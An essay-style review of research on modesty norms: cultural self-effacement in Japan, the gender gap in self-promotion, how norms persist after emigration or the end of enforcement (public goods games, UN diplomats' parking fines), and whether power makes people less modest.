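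Hidden measures are good evidence against the claim that the Japanese consciously feign modesty, but weaker evidence against Yamagishi's view that self-effacement is a habit people fall into without calculation. Someone with that habit might well hesitate before concluding that he had beaten the average. Heine's students also had no financial reason to drop the habit, whereas a bonus made the difference in Sapporo. To settle the matter, researchers would have to repeat Heine's experiment with payment for correct decisions and see whether Japanese students still needed more evidence to conclude that they had succeeded than that they had failed.

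Heine also objects to the Sapporo result. People tend to rate almost any member of their own group above the group's average, even someone they have never met. The 69.2% who claimed to be above average may therefore have been making a general mistake about averages, with little self-flattery. The objection is fair for the bonus group alone, but it doesn't explain why students on a fixed reward, who had the same average in mind, mostly put themselves below it.

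The older evidence from unpaid comparisons is mixed. Heine (2003) lists some studies in which Japanese people rated themselves better than others, some in which they showed no such bias, and several in which they rated themselves worse. One study had different results for men and women. A default strategy could produce this variation, because small differences in procedure might make a self-rating seem more or less like a social occasion. A real but moderate tendency to self-criticism could also produce it if the tendency were measured badly.

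### A model in which the beliefs differ

Some economists think that cultures differ in what people believe about themselves as well as in what they say. In *Self-Esteem, Shame and Personal Motivation*, Dessí and Zhao (2011) built a model in which overconfidence helps people start new things but stops them improving at old ones. Overconfidence is therefore more useful to someone who often has to start again, such as after redundancy or divorce, than to someone who stays in the same job and marriage. They argue that life was more stable in post-war Japan than in the United States, and that this could explain why the Japanese have less flattering views of themselves.

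In the model, a person with ability θ has a probability θ of succeeding at a new project, which costs c and is worth V if it succeeds. People give too much weight to the present, so at the moment of decision they multiply future benefits by a factor β, which is less than 1. If we ignore ordinary discounting, a person starts the project when

βθV > c

If the old project continues instead, he can pay k to work on his weaknesses. This raises the probability of success by φ(θ_max − θ), where θ_max is the highest possible ability and φ is how much of the shortfall the effort makes up. Success is worth W, so he makes the effort when

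βφ(θ_max − θ)W > k

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, let β = 0.7, V = W = 10, c = 4, k = 1.2, φ = 0.5 and θ_max = 0.9, and suppose the man's real ability is 0.5. A new project is worth 5 to him on average and takes effort equivalent to 4, a gain of 1. But when the time comes, he counts the benefit as only 3.5 and doesn't start. If he had forgotten some bad news about himself and believed his ability was 0.6, he would count the benefit as 4.2 and start. Working on an old project would raise its value by 2 and take effort equivalent to 1.2, a gain of 0.8. He does this work if he judges his ability accurately, because he counts the benefit as 1.4. If he believes his ability is 0.6, he sees less to correct, counts the benefit as 1.05 and doesn't do the work.

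Overconfidence thus gains him 1 if he has to start again and loses him 0.8 if he carries on, so he benefits from it on average if the chance of carrying on is below about 56%. In Dessí and Zhao's basic model, a person knows that he may have suppressed bad news and allows for this, so he cannot believe whatever he likes. He can still end up with a higher opinion of himself than if he had remembered the news.

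The model shows how honest differences in self-belief could arise, and therefore why anonymity and payment might fail to remove them, but it doesn't show that they did arise. Dessí and Zhao respond to the worry about unpaid questionnaires by citing an American experiment by Stephen Burks and colleagues, in which 1,016 people had a financial incentive to say correctly which fifth of the group they belonged to on tests of cognitive ability. Well over 60% placed themselves in the top two fifths. This is good evidence that many Americans really do overrate themselves, but it doesn't show whether the Japanese underrate themselves, or rate themselves accurately, when paid to be right.

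Yamagishi also links Japanese modesty to low mobility, since people who can't easily replace their friends and employers have to be careful not to offend them. Evidence that self-ratings become more flattering as changing jobs gets easier in a country would therefore support both theories. The theories differ when students answer anonymously and can earn a bonus, because if Dessí and Zhao are right that modest people believe their self-ratings, a Japanese student should still rate himself less favourably than an American does. The American comparison by Yamagishi and colleagues is evidence against this, and the German one is too small to be strong evidence.

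### Liking oneself without saying so

Other psychologists have tried to avoid self-report by measuring *implicit self-esteem*, the automatic good or bad feeling people have about themselves. In one common test, people sort words by pressing one of two keys. If they are faster when words about themselves share a key with pleasant words than with unpleasant ones, researchers infer that they associate themselves with good things. In a 2007 study, Susumu Yamaguchi, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues gave such tests to students in Japan, China and the United States. All three groups associated themselves with pleasant words, the Japanese at least as strongly as the Americans. Ten years earlier, Shinobu Kitayama and Mayumi Karasawa had found that Japanese people especially like the letters in their own names and the numbers in their birthdays.

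The finding that people think well of themselves when they can't easily control their answers supports Yamagishi only if the tests are sound, and they have serious problems as measures. Jennifer Bosson and colleagues compared several of them in 2000 and found that they hardly correlated with one another, though they should if they all measure the same thing. Carl Falk, Heine and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2015 using Canadian and Japanese samples. A speed test also depends on what the self is compared with, and a person may be quicker with "me" simply because it is more familiar than "them".

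Even a perfect test of how much people like themselves would not show whether they are humble. People can like themselves without thinking they are better than others, just as a mother can love her son without thinking he is the best child in the school. A Japanese student can like the letters in his name and still believe he is an average student, and this evidence gives no reason to think he is less humble than a student who dislikes the letters in his own name.

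### Women, mathematics and employers

American women often describe their performance less favourably than American men do, which some people attribute to a stricter modesty norm for women. Exley and Kessler (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Self-Promotion*, tested this with nearly 3,900 American workers recruited online. In most versions of the experiment, workers answered 20 mathematics and science questions, then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that they had performed well. Another participant, the "employer", would see only one self-evaluation before deciding whether to hire the worker and what to pay.

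The average self-rating was 53, and women rated themselves about 13 points lower than men with the same score. Each extra point made employers about one percentage point more willing to hire, so the lower ratings made women 9 to 12 percentage points less likely to be hired than men who had done equally well.

In a private version with no employer, the workers got the same bonus whatever they said. Both sexes rated themselves lower than before, by almost the same amount, and the gap was again about 13 points. So the gap didn't arise because men exaggerated more for employers or because women held back in front of them. This is quite unlike Yamagishi's default strategy, which people drop when they can earn money by doing so. In the version with an employer, a woman could earn more by describing herself as favourably as an equally good man, and the gap remained.

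Part of the explanation is that women underestimated their scores. On average, women answered 9.94 questions correctly and men 9.34, but women thought they had got 8.77 right and men thought they had got 11.05. Exley and Kessler therefore told the workers exactly how many answers they had right, and how many of 100 other people had done better and worse. The gap shrank to 7 points with employers and 8 in private. Telling people how others with the same score had rated themselves didn't close the gap.

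A woman who knows that she scored 12 out of 20 and how that compares with other people's scores still rates her performance lower than a man with the same score rates his, even with no audience. This looks like an internalized modesty norm, but two other versions of the experiment make that explanation less likely. When the test was of verbal skills, which people stereotypically associate with women, Exley and Kessler found no significant gap in private self-evaluations, whether or not people knew their score. A woman who thought it wrong to praise herself should have held back there as well. And when workers judged somebody else who had the same mathematics and science score as they did, women and men rated that person's performance almost the same. Women therefore applied a stricter standard only to themselves, in a subject that they had presumably heard was not for them.

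Overall, the evidence fits a stereotyped belief about oneself better than a general norm against boasting. A woman with such a belief may accept that she got 12 right and still suspect that she was lucky, or feel that she isn't really a science person. Exley and Kessler also ran a private version with more than 10,000 American schoolchildren. The gap was already more than 10 points among sixth-graders, who are about 11 or 12, so whatever girls learn about themselves and mathematics, many have learned it by that age.

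Girls may still learn a narrower norm, that it is unbecoming to claim to be good at mathematics in particular. Exley and Kessler asked workers how much money they deserved for their performance, up to a dollar, and paid them what they said. In private, women claimed as much as men with the same score. This counts somewhat against the belief explanation, since women who honestly thought they had done worse might be expected to claim less. It fits better with a norm about how one talks, although workers may have claimed more simply because they wanted the money, despite their beliefs or any norm. The verbal test doesn't settle the matter, because it was done only in private, and nobody knows whether women would have praised their verbal skills as freely to an employer.

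### What difference an audience makes

Older studies found that women were more modest in public than in private. Laurie Heatherington and colleagues (1993) asked new college students to predict their first-term grades. Women predicted lower grades than men when someone else would learn of the prediction, but not when they made it privately. We would expect this if the women mostly believed they would do as well as the men but thought it better not to say so.

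Exley and Kessler found no such effect of an audience, but the two audiences were very different. A first-year student who says she expects top grades may make a classmate feel stupid, and she will keep seeing that classmate. The online workers never met their employers, who paid more for confidence and did not learn whether a worker was a woman. People are also expected to praise themselves when they apply for a job. Both results could be right if women are more modest among peers and also doubt themselves in subjects that women are stereotyped as being worse at. Heatherington's students predicted their overall grades, so the stereotype was less relevant.

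Men and women both become less modest in some ways when nobody is listening. In 1995, Roy Baumeister and Stacey Ilko asked students to write about a success in their lives. Students who expected to read their accounts aloud gave more credit to people who had helped them than students who wrote privately did. The private writers may have been just as grateful but not thought it worth mentioning. Still, some of the thanks in a public account seems to be for the audience's benefit.

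The kind of audience that makes people modest differs between countries. Dianne Tice and colleagues found in 1995 that American students described themselves favourably to strangers and more modestly to friends, who would know if they exaggerated. Ishiguro and Murakami's *The effects of interpersonal relationships on self-effacement* (2007) reports a representative Japanese survey in which people effaced themselves more to neighbours and acquaintances than to their spouses, colleagues or best friends. Yamagishi's theory would predict this, since people are least sure what will offend someone they hardly know. The finding also suggests that Japanese students are likely to be more self-effacing with an experimenter, who is a stranger, than with their best friends. Since American students were less modest with strangers than with friends, a comparison of the two countries in which strangers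 ask all the questions will tend to exaggerate the difference.

### Conduct, belief and motive

The designs of these studies differ in what they measure.

| Design | Example | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid self-rating on an anonymous form | The fixed-reward group of Suzuki and Yamagishi | Conduct, including habits that need no audience |
| Payment for a correct self-rating | Their bonus group; the puzzles of Duttle and Shichijo | Belief about one's rank |
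| How much evidence a person wants before deciding | Heine, Takata and Lehman | Belief or habit, without separating them |
| Speed at linking oneself with pleasant words | Yamaguchi, Greenwald and colleagues | Liking for oneself, if anything stable |
| Private self-rating after learning one's score | Exley and Kessler | How a person judges herself once her score is no longer in doubt |
| The same question in public and in private | Heatherington and colleagues | How far conduct depends on an audience |

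None of these studies measures motive directly. To do so, an experimenter would need people who know they have done better than others, and would have to give them a reason to boast other than accuracy. The experimenter could offer each of them money to tell a group of strangers "I am better than most of you" from behind a screen and in a disguised voice, so that nobody could hold it against them. People who had been modest only by default should accept a small sum. Someone who objected to boasting would ask for more, and the lowest sum she would accept would roughly measure A₁ in Akerlof's formula, the discomfort of acting against one's belief in a norm. Someone who merely felt ashamed of boasting might ask for just as much, so the experimenter should also find out whether she would be glad to lose the feeling.

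## What happens to a norm when people leave the community or institution that enforced it?

A norm may take years to fade, but an experimenter can take away someone's audience for only an hour or so. Psychologists can study emigrants for longer, asking what they think of themselves before and after the move. A Japanese student who moves to Vancouver, for example, leaves behind most of the people who would have disapproved if she praised herself.

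### Seven months abroad

In *Move the Body, Change the Self*, Heine and Lehman followed three groups of travellers. Each group completed the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, a questionnaire of ten statements about one's own worth, around departure or arrival and again after about seven months abroad.

| Travellers | Number tested twice | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese exchange students in Vancouver, first group | 35 | 36.7 | 38.5 |
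| Japanese exchange students in Vancouver, second group | 74 | 34.2 | 34.5 |
| Canadians teaching English in Japan | 69 | 43.2 | 42.2 |

The first group's rise just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), and only 35 of the original 84 students came back for the second test. The second group barely changed. Across both groups, the students gained about 0.8 points on average, while the teachers lost about 1 point, a statistically significant drop. The Canadians had started about 8 points above the Japanese, so in seven months each side moved roughly a tenth of the way toward the other's starting score. If the students' low ratings had depended on fear of particular people, the ratings would be expected to rise faster, since most of those people were now an ocean away.

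In the second group, students with a more favourable attitude to Canadian ways gained more (a correlation of 0.32). Heine and Lehman think these students were more open to Canadian values. But they measured the attitude only at the end, so enjoying the stay might instead have led students to think better of both Canada and themselves.

Heine and Lehman compared about 4,700 students in Japan and Canada who differed in how much contact they had had with the West. Japanese students who had never been abroad had the lowest self-esteem. Scores were progressively higher among Japanese who had spent time in a Western country, recent Asian immigrants to Canada, immigrants who had lived there for more than seven years, the second generation, the third generation, and Canadians of European descent. The lowest and highest groups were 1.35 standard deviations apart, a very large difference for this kind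 of research. The third generation, a group of only 38 students, scored about the same as European-Canadians. Heine, Lehman and colleagues had already published a similar analysis using less data in *Is There a Universal Need for Positive Self-Regard?*, so the two do not count as separate evidence.

These groups are not quite one population at different times, so comparing them cannot establish that a self-critical habit takes two or three generations to disappear. The Asian-Canadian students came from several countries, most often from Chinese families, and people who emigrate may already think differently from those who stay.

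Age at migration probably matters too. Heine and Lehman cite interviews with Japanese-born children living in the United States, which Yasuko Minoura reported in 1992. Children who had moved before the age of nine mostly felt American, while those who had moved after 15 never fully adopted American culture, especially in their emotional reactions. A humility norm may therefore last much longer in someone who lived under it until adulthood than in someone who moved away at seven.

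Self-esteem ratings are only indirect evidence of modesty, and they may partly reflect manners. Tafarodi, Shaughnessy and colleagues (2011), in *The Reporting of Self-Esteem in Japan and Canada*, treated the ratings as statements that may differ from what people privately feel. If low ratings are partly a default strategy, as Yamagishi argued, some of the exchange students may only have learned a new way of filling in questionnaires. Heine and Lehman did not record how the students responded to compliments, which would have been a more direct measure of modesty.

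### Did the old norm lapse, or did a new one replace it?

A Japanese student who moves to Canada leaves one set of social expectations and enters another. Heine and Lehman describe North America as a place where people learn to see themselves as independent and to affirm their own good qualities. If the student keeps saying that she is no good at something, her new friends may worry about her. Her self-rating could rise because nobody punishes self-praise any more, or because the people around her now expect it.

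The English teachers' scores fell, so living abroad does not simply raise everyone's self-esteem. But we can't tell whether their scores changed because they left an old norm or because they met a new one, since they did both. They may have become more self-critical because their Japanese colleagues expected it, or because people no longer told them how well they were doing. A better test would follow Japanese students who move to a country with an equally strict humility norm. After a year, their self-ratings should be higher if their modesty depended on the people who enforced it in Japan, but about the same if they were adapting to new enforcers.

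Some psychologists think that people who have lived in two cultures keep both sets of habits and switch between them to suit the setting. If so, a student who had learned to talk like a Canadian would have kept their old habits too, and might be as modest as before a week after going home. The students answered in Japanese both times, which if anything should have brought out their Japanese habits. Testing them again after their return would have helped show whether they had changed or were only switching, but Heine and Lehman report no such test.

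The students also had part of their old community with them. Each exchange programme took more than 90 students from a single Japanese university, so a student who bragged in Vancouver might have been criticised for it back in Japan. Heine and Lehman expect immigrants to change less where they can live among people of the same background. By the same reasoning, a student who was the only Japanese person among Canadians might have changed faster than these students did.

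### A penalty that came and went

Experimenters can withdraw enforcement without relocating anyone. They usually do this with a *public goods game*, in which each player divides money between themselves and a fund that benefits everyone.

Farrow and Romaniuc (2018), in *The Stickiness of Norms*, had French participants play 30 rounds of a game in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens to keep or put in a shared fund. A kept token was worth 1 unit to its owner, while a token in the fund paid 0.4 units to each of the four players. Each player therefore earned the most by giving nothing, even though the group earned the most when everyone gave everything.

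After ten rounds, Farrow and Romaniuc added social enforcement. In some groups, players could anonymously send each other up to ten points of disapproval after each round, with no effect on earnings. In other groups, each player's photograph appeared next to their contribution. Half the groups of each kind also faced a penalty in rounds 11 to 20, when the computer deducted 0.3 units for every token kept. Even with the penalty, a player earned more by keeping a token (0.7 units) than by giving it (0.4 units). The disapproval or photographs continued after the penalty ended.

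| Average contribution, out of 20 | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval, never a penalty | 5.98 | 8.60 | 9.31 |
| Disapproval, with a penalty in rounds 11–20 | 4.07 | 12.45 | 3.69 |
| Photographs, never a penalty | 5.45 | 7.75 | 7.40 |
| Photographs, with a penalty in rounds 11–20 | 6.21 | 13.79 | 9.26 |

After the penalty ended, contributions in the disapproval groups fell far below those of groups that had never had a penalty, even though players could still express disapproval. In the photograph groups, contributions fell but stayed above those of groups with no penalty. Romaniuc and other colleagues had analysed the disapproval results in 2016, apparently using the same sessions, so the later paper does not confirm them independently. There were only 19 disapproval groups in all.

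### How a penalty can displace a motive

*Crowding out* occurs when an external penalty or reward displaces an internal motive. In the best-known example, reported by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in 2000, day-care centres in Israel began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, and they continued to do so after the centres dropped the fine.

Suppose Ruth's grandmother had fined her ten pence for each boast instead of scolding her. Ruth might have stopped asking whether boasting was unkind and started asking whether a boast was worth ten pence. If so, she would have had no reason to hold back once the fines ended.

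This change from an ethical question to a commercial one is one explanation of crowding out, and a loss of trust between people is another. While a penalty is in force, players can't tell whether the others contribute willingly or to avoid the penalty, so when it ends they expect less from one another and give less. Players in Farrow and Romaniuc's disapproval groups gave most while the penalty was in force, unlike the Israeli parents, whose behavior got worse as soon as the fine began. Loss of trust fits the players' pattern quite well, because the damage would appear only when the penalty stopped.

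Farrow and Romaniuc prefer a third explanation, that dropping the penalty signals that the authorities no longer stand behind people who disapprove. After the penalty ended, players sent more disapproval than players in the other groups, so they had not become more tolerant. But the low contributors who received it no longer gave noticeably more in the next round. This is suggestive, though players would naturally send more disapproval as contributions fell, whatever the cause. The response to disapproval also may not differ much between groups, even if it is statistically detectable in one set and not in another.

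The photographs may have helped because players cared about their reputation whether or not an authority backed their critics. Players could also have trusted each other more because nobody was anonymous. However, the disapproval and photograph groups may have come from different cities, which would weaken the comparison. Farrow and Romaniuc ran four sessions in Montpellier and six in Lille, and these numbers match the four disapproval sessions and six photograph sessions. The cities did not differ significantly in the first ten rounds, before any enforcement, but players in each might have reacted differently to a penalty.

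### When the disapproval itself stops

An emigrant no longer faces her neighbours' disapproval or any formal penalty. *What makes a sanction "stick"?* (2012) describes an experiment closer to this situation, with 84 students in groups of four. In each round, they received 4 euros and chose how much to put into a fund. Some could fine each other 1 euro, others could only express disapproval, and a control group could do neither. After six rounds, the program appeared to crash. The experimenter restarted it and told the students that, because of a fault, they could no longer punish anyone. They then played three more rounds.

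Fines had raised contributions more than disapproval while they lasted. Students contributed an average of 3.18 euros under fines, 2.55 under disapproval and 0.87 in the control group. By the final round, the averages were 0.79, 1.56 and 0.54. Relative to the control group, about 60% of the effect of disapproval remained, compared with about 11% of the effect of fines. The players were anonymous, and the computer shuffled the order of contributions each round so that nobody could build a reputation. This makes it harder to explain the remaining 60% as caution about what other players would think.

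Three rounds are too few to show where the decline would have ended. The experimenters expected the norm to disappear eventually if players never regained the ability to express disapproval. In an earlier experiment by David Masclet and colleagues (2003), contributions collapsed when players lost that ability. The later team suggests two reasons for the difference. Their students could blame a computer fault, so they had no reason to think low contributions had become acceptable. They had also played under enforcement from the first round, so they had no earlier selfish habit to return to.

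Both reasons matter when enforcement ends outside the laboratory. A school that drops a rule announces that the conduct is now allowed, but an emigrant hears no such announcement. As far as she knows, people at home still condemn boasting just as much. If she grew up under the norm, she also has no earlier habit of boasting to return to. On this evidence, modesty should last longer in people who leave a strict community than in people whose community publicly drops its rule.

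### Habits carried into new games

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand tested whether people take norms from one setting into another. Participants first played a series of prisoner's dilemmas, in which each of two players can give something up to help the other. Some played in an environment where pairs were likely to meet repeatedly, so cooperating was in their interest, and others played where it was not. Everyone then played one-shot games, with no future interactions to consider. Those from the cooperative environment were more generous. Peysakhovich and Rand write in the published abstract that people carry norms into situations "beyond the reach of the institution".

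Similarly, Michael Stagnaro and colleagues later found that people who had played a public goods game with central punishment gave more in a subsequent dictator game than people who had played without it. In Farrow and Romaniuc's study, however, disapproval groups became less cooperative once a central penalty ended. The studies' different designs may explain this apparent conflict. Farrow and Romaniuc's players stayed in the same game with the same partners, and could see exactly what had changed and who had stopped giving. Stagnaro's players moved on to a different game, where no penalty had been removed and a habit of giving could continue by default.

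An emigrant's position partly resembles both. Like Stagnaro's players, she has new partners, but she still faces the same kinds of situations, such as praise from a teacher or a question about her work, and she can see how other people handle them.

Peysakhovich and Rand argue that people internalize whatever behavior usually benefits them and then follow it without much thought. If so, people should be able to internalize self-promotion as well as humility. Someone who spent ten years in a firm that rewarded self-promotion would pick up a habit of boasting and bring it home, where she might keep it up for a while even though it worked against her.

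Rand had earlier argued, with Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, that people are more cooperative when they decide quickly, as they should be if cooperation is a habit. FORRT's *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat that finding, all of which failed. These failures make it less likely that cooperation is as automatic as the theory implies, although none of the attempts tested whether norms carry over between games. The carry-over experiments took place within a single session, so they cannot show whether the habit would last until the following week.

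### Diplomats who could ignore parking fines

Until November 2002, immunity protected United Nations diplomats in New York from parking fines, and in the five years before that they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, compared diplomats from 149 countries. Kuwait's diplomats averaged 249 unpaid tickets each per year and Egypt's 141, while those from Norway, Sweden, Canada and Japan had none. Penalties alone therefore can't explain why some diplomats obeyed the rules.

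Diplomats from countries with a reputation for corruption tended to have more unpaid parking tickets. Fisman and Miguel estimate that diplomats from a country rated like Norway would have about 80% fewer than those from a country rated like Nigeria. The simple correlation was only about 0.18, and there were many exceptions. Kuwait's diplomats left many tickets unpaid despite their country's fairly good reputation. Colombia and Ecuador had poor reputations, but their diplomats had no unpaid tickets.

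Unlike laboratory players, who had learned their norm half an hour earlier, these diplomats had lived under their home norms all their lives, and the differences between countries persisted through five years without legal enforcement. Diplomats did get more tickets the longer they stayed, and the proportional increase was steepest for those from less corrupt countries. Fisman and Miguel put the overall increase at 8.4% for each extra month, but their calculation uses the logarithm of the number of months, which would mean that doubling a stay raised the rate by only about 6%. By that measure, the increase was about 11% for a country rated like Norway, from a very low starting point, and between 4% and 5% for one rated like Nigeria. The evidence that the home norm eroded faster among diplomats from less corrupt countries is also fragile, because the difference lost statistical significance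 when Fisman and Miguel compared each diplomat only with himself over time.

In the autumn of 2002, the city began removing the diplomatic licence plates of cars with several unpaid tickets. Unpaid violations fell by more than 98%. Diplomats from more corrupt countries still had proportionally more of the few remaining tickets, so the home norms had not disappeared. But the new penalty had a much larger effect than differences in those norms.

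It is less certain that the well-behaved diplomats had internalized anything. A Norwegian diplomat works with other Norwegians every day and has a career at home to return to. Fisman and Miguel looked for signs that home countries punished offenders and found little. They searched 504 European news outlets and found 25 stories about the problem, few of them about the conduct of a country's own diplomats. Officials who collected tickets early in their posting also did not leave New York any sooner. Fisman and Miguel acknowledge that this does not rule out punishment at home, since diplomats who expected it would have parked legally.

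### From parking to boasting

The diplomats' persistence may not carry over to modesty. Emigrants who move to a place where people admire self-promotion can win admiration by being less modest, while the diplomats won none by parking illegally. Modesty could therefore fade faster in such a place than the habit of parking legally did in New York.

Crowding out may matter less for modesty than for contributions to a fund, because communities rarely fine people for boasting. They laugh at boasters, as the Ju/'hoansi do, or treat them coldly. If the experiment with the computer fault is a guide, a norm enforced this way should fade more slowly than one backed by fines. The experiment's rates of decline are less likely to apply to modesty, because the students had followed their norm for six rounds rather than since childhood.

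The evidence from the diplomats and the players is also only about conduct. A diplomat who always paid for parking may still have thought himself far superior to the Kuwaiti diplomats.

Fisman and Miguel suggest that diplomats became bolder about parking illegally after getting away with it a few times or hearing that colleagues had. If modesty fades the same way, how many unpunished boasts an emigrant hears should matter more than how long she has lived abroad. A woman who works alone and seldom does anything that strangers would praise might stay modest for life without ever testing the norm. One who joined a sales team would hear colleagues boast every week and soon find out that nobody minded.

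## Does gaining power make people less modest?

The head of that sales team can boast more safely than anyone who works for her, because she decides their bonuses. A person with power over others can ignore much of their disapproval or make them regret expressing it, so few people need approval less. This protection is broader than that of the diplomats in New York, who could ignore one kind of fine.

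In *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003), the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson explained the effects of power by two tendencies. One is *approach*, in which people pursue rewards and act on what they want, and the other is *inhibition*, in which they watch for threats and hold back. Power brings more rewards and freedom, so it should encourage approach. People without power face more threats and punishment, so they should pay close attention to others and control what they say. For example, a junior employee who wants to mention a prize she has won has to consider how her boss will react, while a boss who wants to mention his own prize has less reason to consider her reaction.

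Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson predicted that powerful people would more often behave in socially inappropriate ways, and that their behaviour would be more consistent, presumably because they adapt less to whoever is present. Someone who sincerely dislikes boasting should therefore stay modest after a promotion, and may even become more modest because she no longer has to sell herself. So the theory doesn't imply that power makes everyone boastful.

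### Four explanations for a boastful boss

Suppose Ruth now runs a company and opens every meeting with an account of her own achievements. Power may have made her think better of herself or care less about other people. She may always have wanted to boast and only now feel safe doing so. The company may have promoted her because she was already boastful. Or her staff may have praised her so often that she now sincerely overrates herself.

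An experimenter can rule out the effects of promotion by giving people power at random. It is harder to tell whether power changed Ruth or let her act on a wish she already had, because we would need to know how she would have behaved as a trainee if nobody could have held it against her. Sturm and Antonakis (2013), in *Interpersonal Power*, think power can change people profoundly and also gives them the freedom to express themselves.

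### Leaders with real control over money

The best experiments give some participants actual control over what others earn. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, describe two of these, both with students at a Swiss business school. In the first, 162 students became leaders and made one anonymous decision about their own pay and that of one or three followers in the same room. They could leave the payments alone, give up 10 points so that the followers got more, or take an extra 50 points at a total cost to the followers of 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which was to take an extra 150 points at a total cost of 180. The researchers estimated the probability that a leader would take extra points:

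| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

The researchers assigned the roles at random, so selfish people seeking power can't explain the differences. Flattery can't explain them either, because the followers had no say.

In the second experiment, the researchers first asked everyone what a responsible leader should do and told them the result. Only about 3% said the leader should take extra points. Then 168 students led for 15 rounds, all starting with one follower and three options. After five rounds, 72 of them got two more followers, and after another five they got the option of taking 150 points. Among leaders who had not endorsed taking extra points, 46.8% of those whose power stayed the same never took any in the last ten rounds, compared with only 19.4% of those who gained power.

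Bendahan and colleagues explain this with a formula much like Akerlof's. Leaving out the leader's fixed starting pay, his utility is

U(x) = lx − d(p) × max(x − n, 0)

Here x is how far the leader's choice favours himself, l is what he earns from each unit of x, and n is the highest x the norm allows. He feels discomfort only when x is greater than n, and d(p) is the discomfort for each unit above n. The researchers assume that d(p) falls as his power, p, rises. On this account, power weakens the inner penalty that Akerlof called A₁, even for norms the leader has endorsed.

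The results fit this assumption, but they don't establish it. When a leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60, while three followers lost 20 each. A leader might find it easier to take a little from several people than a lot from one, without caring any less about the norm. The fourth option also made breaking the norm more profitable. If breaking the norm bothers a leader as much as losing 100 points would, however much he takes, he will refuse an extra 50 points but accept an extra 150, even though he cares about the norm just as much. In the second experiment, the estimated probability that a newly powerful leader would take extra points in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when he got more followers, a change that just missed statistical significance. It then rose to 39% when he could take 150 points.

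More than half of the leaders who gained no power also broke the norm they had endorsed. They were anonymous and their followers could do nothing to them, so the experiment compared leaders who had different amounts of control but were all fairly safe. It did not compare leaders who faced punishment with leaders who didn't.

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) varied the same two parts of power in *Does power corrupt the mind?*. Leaders with more followers used less principled moral reasoning, while leaders with more ways of dividing the money had more opportunity to act in their own interest. If that holds up, controlling more people may change how leaders think, while having more options may mainly give them more room to act on selfishness they already had.

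### From greed to modesty

A leader who takes extra money hasn't boasted, and may not think he is better than his followers. But the second Swiss experiment has some bearing on modesty because the researchers measured honesty with a personality scale, usually called "Honesty-Humility", that includes questions about modesty. Students who scored high on it took less at the start, but the researchers found no sign that the trait protected them from the effect of gaining power. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a modest temperament is enough protection, although we can't tell from a combined score what modesty contributes by itself.

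Mead and her colleagues (2018) studied something closer to immodesty, which was how power changed people's scores for two parts of narcissism, grandiosity and entitlement (the belief that one deserves more than others). Dolan (2018) reports in *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* that power increased entitlement among people with high testosterone, who were also more willing to exploit their position. Bendahan and colleagues similarly found that power led to the most norm-breaking among leaders with high testosterone. Neither team assigned testosterone levels at random, so something else associated with high testosterone may explain the difference.

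Someone who feels entitled is placing herself above others, so becoming more entitled makes her less humble, though not necessarily less modest. *Power shapes power construal* reports three recent studies in which people in a powerful position tended to describe power as something to use for the good of others, and a sense of entitlement helped explain why. A president who calls himself a servant of the people may therefore be talking modestly because he feels entitled to be in charge.

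### Remembering power

Many experiments on power use *power priming*, which gives participants no actual control over anyone. Participants typically write about a time when they had power over someone, or someone had power over them, and then do a task or answer questions. Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021), in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, cite a review of 399 experiments in which priming accounted for 54% of the power manipulations. They suspected that priming lets participants guess what the researcher hopes to find.

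In a preliminary test with 606 people, 44% of those who wrote about power guessed that the study concerned power or control, compared with 15% in a version where some people distributed lottery tickets to others. In the main study, with over 1,600 people, those in the powerful groups described themselves as slightly more willing to take risks, but they did not take significantly more risks in two tasks where their choices affected their earnings. A questionnaire about one's own merits has the same weakness as these self-descriptions, because anyone who expects powerful people to be self-satisfied can give the answer they think the researcher wants without losing any money.

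Galinsky, Turek and colleagues (2024), in *Are many sex/gender differences really power differences?*, take a more favourable view of the research. They collected 270 statistically significant effects of power, including more positive self-evaluation among people with more power, and examined the distribution of the p-values (a P-curve). The p-values clustered near zero, which would not be expected if researchers had found nothing real and published only their lucky results. This is good evidence that luck doesn't explain all the effects, but participants who behaved as they thought the researchers wanted could also produce a real and repeatable difference.

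Attempts to replicate priming experiments have often failed. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* reports five attempts to confirm that power improves motor skill, none of which found a strong effect. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* looks beyond power to social priming in general, covering 70 close replications of 49 findings. Only twelve (17%) had a significant result in the original direction. Teams that included one of the original researchers succeeded in twelve of 18 attempts, and other teams in none of 52.

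The priming research most relevant to modesty is *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, which describes three preregistered studies of whether power makes people care less about what others think of them. In the first two, priming failed to make people feel more powerful. In the third, people who remembered having power felt somewhat more powerful than a control group (4.77 against 4.37 on a seven-point scale), but they cared about their reputations just as much. Remembering past power doesn't protect people from disapproval now, though, so real power could still make them care less about their reputations.

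Researchers have also had trouble measuring the experience of gaining power, as distinct from having it. *Redefining power in social psychology*, the editorial of a recent special issue, describes a new questionnaire for this, which Bartholomaeus and colleagues developed because experimenters had no validated one.

### Does a moral identity survive promotion?

If power frees people to act on what they care about, those who have internalized a norm should keep following it when they gain power. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), by Katherine DeCelles and three colleagues, is the best lead on this. They measured *moral identity*, or how important being moral is to someone's sense of who they are. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, and people with a strong one acted less selfishly.

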